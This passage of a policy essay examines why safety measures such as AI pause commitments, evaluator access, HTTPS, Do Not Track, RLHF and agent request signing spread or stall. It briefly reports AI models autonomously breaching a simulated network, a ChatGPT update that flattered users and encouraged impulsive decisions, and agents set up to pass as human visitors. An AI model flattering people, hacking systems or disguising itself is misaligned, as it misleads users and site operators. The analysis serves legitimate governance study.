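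Twenty days later, on 30 November, the company went further and announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The essay also sets out principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

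The pause is some evidence that a company will sometimes hold back alone. But it is narrower than the original commitment, which covered development as well as deployment. A company that keeps a model from customers loses sales, but its staff can still use the model to build its successor, which is the use the threshold concerns. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as current, so the company had not made the pause a standing rule.

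### OpenAI's "Critical" models

OpenAI's framework also has levels. In the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical", the top level, also needed them during development. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks.

The measurement behind that rating is much clearer than the one behind Anthropic's threshold. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier in some respects because nobody was defending the network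 and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still said the result supported OpenAI's rating.

GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by then. Its release may still have complied with OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to release a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough. The institute ran its test with the safeguards off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what customers could get them to do. A clear result therefore shifted the argument to whether the safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI had a strong commercial interest in the answer.

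### What if a rival releases an unsafe model?

Some frameworks let a company relax its own rules if a competitor behaves worse. These "marginal-risk" clauses came up in July 2026 at a meeting on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the code on marking. As Uuk describes them, a provider could consider deploying unsafe models if competitors start advancing the frontier by doing so. OpenAI included a version in its April 2025 framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

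The reasoning is that a second unsafe model adds less danger than the first, because anybody who wants to misuse one already can. Withholding it would then lose the company customers and protect few people. But small additions can accumulate. If the first unsafe release creates a 2% chance of disaster each year and four rivals each add half a percentage point, each rival could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, even though together they doubled the risk to 4%.

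The European Commission's AI Office told the meeting that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures. Gathering the evidence may be difficult, because a rival has the best information about whether its own model is unsafe. A company under pressure to release also has a reason to treat weak evidence as sufficient.

### Assessors inside the companies

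The companies' main institutional response has been to give outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

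The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewers' access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR. They had agreed to this before the new arrangement began. The table compares the review with other recent work.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to the text |
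|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it, but it made no redactions |
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model through an API, and some company information | Review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| METR's November study of acceleration | Internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |
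| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees can see | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Information within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of what such access can achieve. METR worked with internal records for about 11 weeks, though it did not try the unreleased models itself. It was free to publish its main conclusions, including one that was unwelcome to Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Those forecasts bear directly on a threshold that Anthropic said, based on its expectations, that it had met.

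Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, they serve safety as well as commercial purposes, since publishing the methods could speed up the race the threshold is meant to control. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

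Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. If legislators kept the evidence secret, they could see it without exposing it to the company's rivals.

Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal powers and depends on an agreement with the company it examines. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and credit to use them. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor that needs a company's cooperation for its next study may still hesitate to offend it. Neither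 METR nor the other assessors can order a company to delay a model.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Outside assessors also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

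The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

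The public evidence does not settle who is right, because it does not show what information the researchers shared or what their instructions allowed. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share secrets, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But employees who saw colleagues dismissed in a dispute involving METR may be more cautious when answering assessors' questions, whatever the reason for the dismissals. About five weeks later, OpenAI announced its agreement to let METR work inside the company. A written rule on what staff may tell assessors, agreed with the assessors in advance, would reduce employees' caution and make a real breach easier to prove.

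## Which safety fixes spread without a legal mandate?

Most of the stalled fixes needed many organisations to act, and most started without a law behind them. A list of failures cannot show whether these or other shared features caused them, because successful fixes may have the same features. Web encryption is now almost universal, although it needed millions of website owners to act and few of them had a legal duty to do so. Do Not Track, a privacy signal from the same period, also depended on websites, and it failed despite having the support of every major browser.

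### How encryption became normal

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops anyone between the reader and the website, such as the operator of a café's wifi network, from reading or altering the page. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a signed file proving it controls its web address. Browsers accept certificates only from organisations they trust, called certificate authorities.

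Netscape introduced HTTPS in the 1990s, but by 2015 only 30% to 45% of the pages people loaded in Google's Chrome browser used it. The encryption worked and barely slowed websites down, but certificates were hard to get. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Installing one often took an administrator over an hour, and the work had to be repeated when it expired. About one certificate in five lapsed before its owner renewed it.

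Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that Aas and several of his co-authors helped found, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves control of the address (for instance, by publishing a file that the authority specifies), installs the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal.

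By 2019, 72% to 95% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS, depending on the operating system. The share reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and has changed little since, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

ISRG (2019), which runs Let's Encrypt, says the service played a "pivotal role" in this growth. That is probably true for small websites but less so for large ones. In January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 57% of valid certificates but secured under 4% of the encrypted connections made in a test version of Firefox. Most browsing happens on a few big sites, which could always afford a certificate, and many of them switched to encryption after reports of mass surveillance and tampering.

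The evidence that cost and effort mattered is better for small sites. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues compared the million most popular websites in August 2017, excluding the top 10,000. The table shows how many of these sites supported HTTPS at three hosting companies and among sites that ran their own servers.

| Where the site was hosted | What the owner had to do | Sites with HTTPS |
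|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Nothing, because HTTPS was free and automatic | 81% |
| OVH | Nothing, because HTTPS was free and automatic | 49% |
| GoDaddy | Pay extra, on most plans | 24% |
| Own server | Obtain and install a certificate | 25% |

These are correlations, and owners who care about security may have chosen Cloudflare for that reason. The gap between Cloudflare and OVH also shows that price and effort were not the only factors. But hosting companies clearly reduced the problem as Weinberg recommended, by replacing many decisions with a few. By 2019 around 200 of them had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and one group's network included nearly 34 million web addresses with Let's Encrypt certificates.

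### Browser makers as regulators

Cheap certificates removed one obstacle to encrypting websites, and browser makers and search engines gave site owners reasons to do it. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search rankings. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, describes how Chrome and Firefox began in early 2017 to warn people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Browsers also reserved some new features for encrypted sites. In 2018 Chrome began to label every HTTP site "Not Secure", according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025).

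That label came too late to explain the early growth, since most desktop browsing was already encrypted by February 2017. It was better suited to getting the remaining sites to adopt HTTPS. Google has since planned a stronger measure. Starting in October 2026, Chrome would ask users for permission before they first visit any public site without HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues could consider this only because so few sites would still trigger the warning. In 2015 it would have interrupted people constantly, and many might have learned to ignore it or switched browsers.

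In the adoption condition, browsers raised p, the chance of being caught, to almost 1. A browser has to determine whether a connection is encrypted in order to open it, so it checks every site on every visit without an inspector or a complaint. The penalty F is the loss of visitors who see the browser's warning and leave. New York's bias audit law set larger penalties, but an employer that ignored it was unlikely to be caught.

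Browser makers also decided who could issue certificates. Let's Encrypt first considered buying an authority that browsers already trusted, for an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, it persuaded one, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, which made them work in nearly every browser immediately. An earlier scheme called DANE would also have let sites prove their identity for free, but browsers had to support it first. Browser makers had no reason to add that support while no websites used DANE, so website owners had no reason to adopt it. Aas and colleagues found that almost nobody had deployed DANE seven years after it was published.

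HTTPS spread without a general legal mandate, but a few private companies set rules for it, checked whether websites complied and punished those that didn't. The US government required HTTPS for federal websites, but these are a small part of the web. Private rule-making was quick and worked across borders, but website owners had no vote on it, and it depended on browser makers wanting the same thing as the public. Google also had commercial reasons to want HTTPS, since encryption stops internet providers from inserting their own advertisements into web pages.

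### A signal that websites gained by ignoring

Do Not Track required much less engineering. When a user turned it on, the browser added "DNT: 1" to each request it sent, meaning that the user preferred not to be tracked from site to site. Researchers suggested the idea in 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed it the next year. By 2018 all the major browsers had built it in, according to *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards.

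The Do Not Track signal reached websites without trouble, but they were free to ignore it. W3C's specification defined how to send the preference but left open what a site had to do in response. Many sites earned money from advertising companies that tracked their visitors across the web. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) reports that only nine companies publicly said they supported Do Not Track. W3C closed the project in January 2019, citing a lack of "sufficient deployment" (*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, 2019).

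A hypothetical website shows how Do Not Track differs from HTTPS. It earns $10,000 a year from advertising, $4,000 of which depends on tracking. Encryption is worth $100 a year to it in customers' trust. A paid certificate costs $178 and takes two hours of work at $50 an hour, for a total of $278. If 15% of visitors turn on Do Not Track, respecting their requests costs the site 15% of the $4,000, or $600 a year. The software for this is free, and L is zero in the table, on the assumption that no customers move to rivals.

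| Measure | B + pF | C + L | Does the site adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS with a paid certificate | $100 | $278 | No |
| HTTPS with a free, automatic certificate | $100 | $0 | Yes |
| HTTPS with a paid certificate, and a browser warning that would drive away $500 of business | $100 + $500 | $278 | Yes |
| Do Not Track | −$600 | $0 | No |

For Do Not Track, the private benefit B is negative. Cheaper software cannot fix that, and an agreement among rivals might not either, since they would all lose revenue. The signal became less attractive to websites as more people used it. It costs this site $600 when 15% of visitors use it, and would cost $4,000 if all of them did. Hils and colleagues recount that a large advertising trade body left the talks when Microsoft announced it would turn the signal on by default. The industry's main trade organisation pulled out in 2013, according to the digital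 rights group EFF.

HTTPS and Do Not Track also differ in whether a browser can check compliance, which may have mattered as much. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, but not what a company does with its record of a visit, so a browser maker that wanted to punish sites for ignoring Do Not Track would have struggled to identify them. The most it could do was block known trackers for everyone. Google, which makes Chrome, had a financial reason not to do this because it earns most of its money from advertising.

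The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C recommended in 2002, let a website publish its privacy policy in a form that a browser could check against the user's preferences. About 20,000 sites used it in 2010. But many published invalid policies, nearly all of which got the sites' cookies past Internet Explorer's default settings, according to World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures*. Sites faced no penalty for publishing a false policy, and an honest one could get their cookies blocked. Lorrie Cranor, who led the P3P working group, wrote in Communications of the ACM that "not a single regulator stepped in" when researchers exposed the invalid policies.

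Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is technically almost the same. Both are browser settings that send a short signal. Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control is backed by California law, which requires websites to treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. The state's attorney general began enforcing this in 2022. Firefox has since removed its Do Not Track checkbox and directs users to a setting based on the new signal, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes*.

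### Safety training that customers wanted

In AI, one fix that spread without a mandate was training software on people's judgments instead of a hand-written goal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They saw it partly as safety research, because a badly written goal can make a system do something nobody wanted.

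OpenAI later applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers used its scores to train GPT-3 further, producing InstructGPT.

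People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. InstructGPT's extra training took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not do significantly better on tests of bias.

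OpenAI made these models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed that November. Rivals adopted the method without any law or agreement. In the adoption condition, B was large and the first-mover penalty was negative, because the company that went first won customers. Developers still use human ratings, but they also have AI models score answers against written principles, and train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

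The method spread because it pleased users, which limits the safety it can provide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. The flattery was embarrassing and easy to see, so OpenAI had its own reasons to reverse the update. Users' ratings are less likely to reveal harm to other people. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay won't give it a low rating just because a teacher can't tell that ChatGPT wrote it.

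### Were the stalled fixes just not good enough?

A simpler explanation is that the stalled fixes did not work well enough, and that companies will adopt better versions without pressure. Human feedback supports this view, because it spread as soon as it produced a better product. HTTPS does too, if working well enough includes being cheap and easy to install. Text watermarks do have serious weaknesses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) said it was unclear whether existing watermarking methods could achieve what policymakers wanted from them.

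The explanation fits less well when adoption changed but the technology did not. Websites could ignore one browser privacy signal, but California law now requires them to obey a nearly identical one. Similarly, OpenAI had a working text watermark but left it unused until EU law required AI-generated text to be marked.

Advertising companies ignored Do Not Track but adopted a much more complicated signal. After the EU enacted its General Data Protection Regulation, an industry body designed the Transparency and Consent Framework, which runs many of the cookie pop-ups on European websites. It asks users about up to ten uses of their data and passes the answers to hundreds of companies. Hils and colleagues counted 684 participating advertising companies in February 2021, compared with almost none for Do Not Track. The framework offered those companies a legal basis for continuing to track people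 who agreed. Privacy law created the demand for the framework, so its adoption was not purely voluntary, but it rules out complexity as the reason advertisers ignored Do Not Track.

Poor quality therefore explains part of why these fixes stalled, more so for text watermarks than for Do Not Track. A text watermark that survived paraphrasing and never caused an honest student to be accused would answer two of OpenAI's objections, though some users would like it even less. Perfecting the Do Not Track signal would have changed nothing, because websites were already receiving it.

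A few cases chosen in hindsight cannot establish a general law. HTTPS was also unusually lucky in its gatekeepers, and a different sample of successes might suggest other causes.

### What could better engineering change?

Research that cuts the cost of a measure helps when an organisation already gains a little from adopting it, as small websites did from encryption. It does not help much when adoption would reduce its revenue. Besides good software, Let's Encrypt needed sponsors for an annual budget of about $3 million, round-the-clock staff and the trust of browser makers.

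Engineers can also design a safety fix so that companies benefit from adopting it. Training on human feedback did this by making models both more helpful and somewhat safer. EFF tried something similar with Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks trackers but lets through companies that promise to honour Do Not Track under EFF's own rules. A company that complied could reach users it would otherwise lose. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise saw regulators and the growth of tracker blocking as the two threats that might eventually make the industry respect users' wishes.

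A third possibility is to let outsiders check compliance, which raises p. Such checks are central to what Reuel and colleagues call technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. They argue that officials often lack the information to know when to step in and the tools to carry out their policies. Their catalogue of open problems includes confirming what data a company trained a model on, checking what its chips are computing, and giving researchers access to a dataset without exposing private information.

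Tools like these could help with several of the failures described earlier. If an auditor could confirm a statement about a model without seeing the secrets behind it, a company would have a weaker excuse for redacting the evidence. A regulator with legal powers but few technical staff could use the tools to test more companies. In such cases technical limits hold the institution back, and calling the problem institutional could lead funders to neglect the research needed to overcome them.

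*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring AI development, verifying companies' claims or enforcing limits, and rates how feasible each one is. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural testing alone cannot confirm the claims that rules now call for companies to make. It recommends letting evaluators examine models' inner workings under existing voluntary access agreements, rather than waiting for new laws or institutions.

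That recommendation could bring results sooner, but it leaves the company in control of the check. A browser can test a website's encryption without asking permission, but an evaluator who wants to look inside a model needs the developer's permission, and a chip that reports on its own use needs a manufacturer to build it and customers to accept it. Hardware that reveals a secret training run might also let a government spy on people using their computers lawfully. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and say that solving every problem on their list would still not solve AI governance.

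Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If a new tool raised the chance of catching a company from 5% to 90% but the company faced no penalty, pF would still be zero. Browser makers could both detect an unencrypted site and turn visitors away from it. Cloud providers and app stores come closest to that position in AI, because they can set conditions for the products they carry. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so a strict rule could cost them money too.

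## What early signs show that a technical solution alone will fall short?

Long before most of the cases above, researchers proposed tests for whether a technical solution would be enough. In 2001, the computer scientist Ross Anderson suggested looking at who pays when a system fails. In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for making this judgment.

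### Why vaccines improved faster than reading lessons

Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule for technological fixes is that the technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine acts almost entirely inside the body, so it protects children even in what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method works only through a teacher, and a method that suits one class may fail in another.

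The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by criteria that few dispute. Because vaccines clearly prevent disease, doctors, parents, schools and insurers can coordinate around them despite some opposition. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

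Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule is that research helps most when it improves an existing standard technical core. Vaccination has had one for more than two centuries, and it came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, not from basic science. When a problem does not meet the rules, they thought funders should present research on it as a long-term search for knowledge with a significant chance of failure.

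One early sign that a technical solution alone will fall short is that it has no effect until someone decides how to respond to it. A watermark in a student's AI-generated essay, for example, does nothing until a teacher can read it and decides what to do about it. HTTPS, by contrast, protects a connection as soon as the website and the browser use it.

The rules are harder to apply to a problem whose outcome is still unknown. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* recounts how Sarewitz and Nelson used them to argue that climate research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air instead of on low-emission energy. Since then, solar power has become cheap and widespread, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of emissions. One likely reason is that a company can sell the electricity from its solar panels but earns little from capturing carbon dioxide unless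 somebody pays it to, and the three rules do not cover who pays.

### Who pays when a system fails?

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* starts from a survey of cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

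Countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that liability caused the whole difference. But it fits Anderson's general argument that trouble is likely when the party that can protect a system does not suffer if the protection fails. He later described this in *The Threat* as a system breaking when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

Anderson's other example concerned attackers who take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. He thought computer owners might pay $100 for software to protect themselves, but not $1 to stop their machines from being used against Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed a remedy that changes who bears the cost without changing the technology. He would make the networks that carry the traffic pay for the damage, since they could pressure their customers or supply the software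 themselves.

Anderson's test would have revealed the main weakness of Content Credentials, because a platform that deletes a credential does not suffer when a viewer is fooled. It would not have helped much with COMPAS, where people disagreed about what counted as failure.

### Eight questions to ask early

These eight questions combine the older tests with the difficulties from the AI cases. Each question has a one-word name in brackets.

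| Question | Warning sign | Case that shows it | When the sign was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the payer benefit? (Payer) | Whoever bears the cost gains little or loses money | Do Not Track | 2009, when researchers suggested it |
| Would a firm adopt it if rivals did not? (Rivals) | Customers say they would leave | ChatGPT's text watermark | April 2023, in OpenAI's survey |
| How many independent parties must act? (Parties) | Nobody benefits until several organisations cooperate | Content Credentials | 2021, when work on the standard began |
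| Can outsiders check? (Checks) | Only the developer has the evidence | Model cards | 2018, in the original proposal |
| Does the regulated party decide whether the rule applies? (Opt-out) | The duty depends on facts that only this party knows | New York's bias audits | 2023, before enforcement began |
| Is there an agreed measure of success? (Measure) | Opponents cite different figures, all of them correct | COMPAS | 2016, in the dispute with ProPublica |
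| Does anyone have the power and budget to act on a bad result? (Power) | No outside body can order a change | Safety frameworks | 2023, when companies published them |
| Has a working prototype sat unused? (Unused) | The method is ready but has no launch date | ChatGPT's text watermark | 2023 inside OpenAI, August 2024 outside |

Most of these signs were visible before anyone had built much. The two from OpenAI came later and were private at first, so an outside researcher would have had to run a survey or find an employee willing to talk to learn about them.

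### Where would the signs have misled?

In 2014, many small websites had little reason to pay for HTTPS, but free certificates soon removed that obstacle. The warning is more serious when whoever must adopt a measure would lose money even if it were free, as with Do Not Track.

OpenAI's survey would have been a poor way to predict what Google would do, since Google put a watermark into Gemini while ChatGPT had none. A survey of one company's customers cannot reveal how much its rivals have to lose or how they see the risk.

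The number that matters is how many parties must act before the first one benefits. Counting everyone who had to act would have wrongly predicted that HTTPS would fail, since it needed millions of website owners, but each of them could start alone and benefit immediately. *Protocol Success* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), a guide for engineers who write internet standards, lists this quality, "incremental deployability", among the factors behind success.

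Anyone could check whether a platform kept Content Credentials by posting a file that carried them and inspecting the result. Platforms still deleted the credentials, so easy outside checking did not secure adoption.

A company that assesses itself can still reach an inconvenient conclusion. Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research while it was preparing to sell shares, though METR's study a few days earlier may have made it harder to say otherwise.

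Engineers removed most of the measured bias in the health software despite disagreement about fairness in general. Researchers can often agree that something is a fault without agreeing on a complete definition of success.

Someone looking only for a regulator would have missed the browser makers, who had more power over websites than most governments did. An unused prototype is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the cause. In the case of HTTPS, engineers could fix much of the problem.

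### Scoring the cases

The table scores each case as it stood in the year shown. A score of 1 means a clear warning, ½ a partial warning, and 0 no warning. The opt-out score is 0 if there was no rule to opt out of.

| Case | Payer | Rivals | Parties | Checks | Opt-out | Measure | Power | Unused | Total | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to pause (2023) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 6½ | No |
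| Text watermarks (2023) | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 6 | Little before the EU law |
| Do Not Track (2011) | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5½ | In browsers, not websites |
| Bias mitigation (2018) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4½ | Partly |
| New York's bias audits (2023) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 4½ | Little, despite the law |
| Content Credentials (2023) | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 4 | Partly |
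| Model cards (2019) | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 3 | Yes, but often thin |
| HTTPS (2014) | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2½ | Yes |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The two clearest successes have the lowest totals, but this is weak evidence that the questions predict outcomes. One author chose the questions and assigned the scores, already knowing how the cases had turned out. With eight questions and only nine cases, some set of scores would very likely fit the outcomes.

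Small changes in judgment also affect the scores. Someone in 2014 could have believed that encryption had no benefit for most websites and that browser makers would never penalize sites without it, and would then have given HTTPS a 3½, which is higher than the score for model cards.

The payer column separates the solutions that spread from those that stalled almost as well as the total does. All six cases with a full warning in that column stalled or spread only partly, and the only case with no warning in it spread quickly. The other columns are more useful for choosing a remedy. For example, Content Credentials need platforms to cooperate, while New York's audits need a rule that employers cannot avoid by interpreting it in their favor. The power column matters little when the payer benefits, which is why human feedback spread even though nobody could require it.

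A high total is not a reason to abandon the research. Text watermarks scored 6 but became useful once the EU required marking, partly because researchers had already worked out how to make them. The score suggests only that another paper on watermarks would not have persuaded OpenAI to start using one in 2023.

### Has anyone tested predictions like these?

The closest tests of such signs concern internet standards, which are far more numerous than AI safety measures. Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues studied about 250 standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical rules, in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017). They examined which features of a standard, such as whether it had an established competitor, were associated with success. Standards that the whole internet had to adopt were less successful.

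*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) then measured how well such features predict which standards people will use. Given one standard that succeeded and one that failed, a model using the earlier study's features would pick the successful one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With added information about the documents, their authors and the emails discussing them, the best model reached 84% on a smaller set of 155 standards.

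The 84% figure is probably too optimistic for an early forecast. Some of the added information, such as how often other standards cited a document in the year after its publication, was not available at the start. The researchers also began with 177 possible features, more than the number of standards, which makes it easy to find patterns that will not hold for new standards. The 65% figure better reflects what a researcher can learn from a proposal itself, and it is only modestly better than guessing.

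IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, shows how such a forecast can fail. Guérin (2018), who co-wrote the 2017 study, reports in the talk *Network Technology Adoption* that the team's model gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success, compared with a success rate of about 60% for standards in general. IPv6 did not work directly with the old system, offered little beyond more addresses and needed changes across the whole internet. Internet providers, websites and equipment makers each had little reason to move before the others.

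Yet by the time of the talk, 28% of the 1,000 most popular websites supported IPv6, and the share was growing. The old addresses had run out and begun to cost money, governments had required some use of IPv6, and the equipment had improved. The model correctly predicted that adoption would be hard, since it had already taken more than 20 years, but it had no way to account for changes in incentives. Incentives could also change in any case with a high score in the table.

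The researchers also used the model to test alternative designs. If IPv6 had worked with the old system, spread step by step and needed no changes to other standards, its estimated chance of success would have been 75%. Engineers may not have been able to build that version, because the longer addresses forced changes elsewhere. But designers could use the model in this way to check for such signs before a design is fixed.

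### A live test: identifying AI agents

AI agents now shop, book travel and fill in forms for people. Many work from a company's servers, so their requests reach a website from a computer run by Meta or OpenAI instead of the customer's own. An agent can include its name in each request, but Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, points out that this label is easy to fake.

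*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method that would make it much harder to fake an agent's identity. The agent uses a private key to sign each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site checks the signature with a public key that the agent's company publishes on its website. Content Credentials also rely on a private and a public key. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the method has no quick way to cancel a stolen key. The company can delete the key from its list, but a site may keep accepting it until the site updates its copy of the list.

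*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found from public documents and correspondence with developers that only one of 30 leading agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Six of the 30 were set up to look like ordinary human visitors. Google began to sign some of its agent's requests during 2026. Meta started in October without announcing it and had signed only a small number by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

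Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) lists 14 problems that agents cause, including disputed purchases and articles read without anyone seeing the advertisements. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that websites bear the cost of nearly all of them. Cloudflare has an interest in this conclusion because it sells websites tools for managing agents, but the companies that run agents would still have to do the signing.

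Those companies benefit if a signature gets their agents past security checks. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, describes agents that failed human-verification tests even on the site of a partner, Walmart. Signatures could fix this kind of mistake, but they would not help at Amazon, which blocks Meta's agent on purpose, and they could make such blocking easier.

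Suppose 10% of websites block unsigned agents by mistake, and signing an agent cuts this to 2%. If another 5% of sites use the signature to block agents deliberately, a signed agent is blocked by 7% of sites and its operator still gains. If 10% do so, the agent is blocked by 12%, and the operator would do better to leave it unsigned. Rivals that imitate human visitors would then have an advantage.

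Other signs are more encouraging. Anyone with a website can send an agent to it and check whether the request carries a valid signature. One site and one agent company can benefit without waiting for others. A few companies could also cover much of the traffic. Two companies' agents made most of the agent requests one security firm saw in a month, according to *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026).

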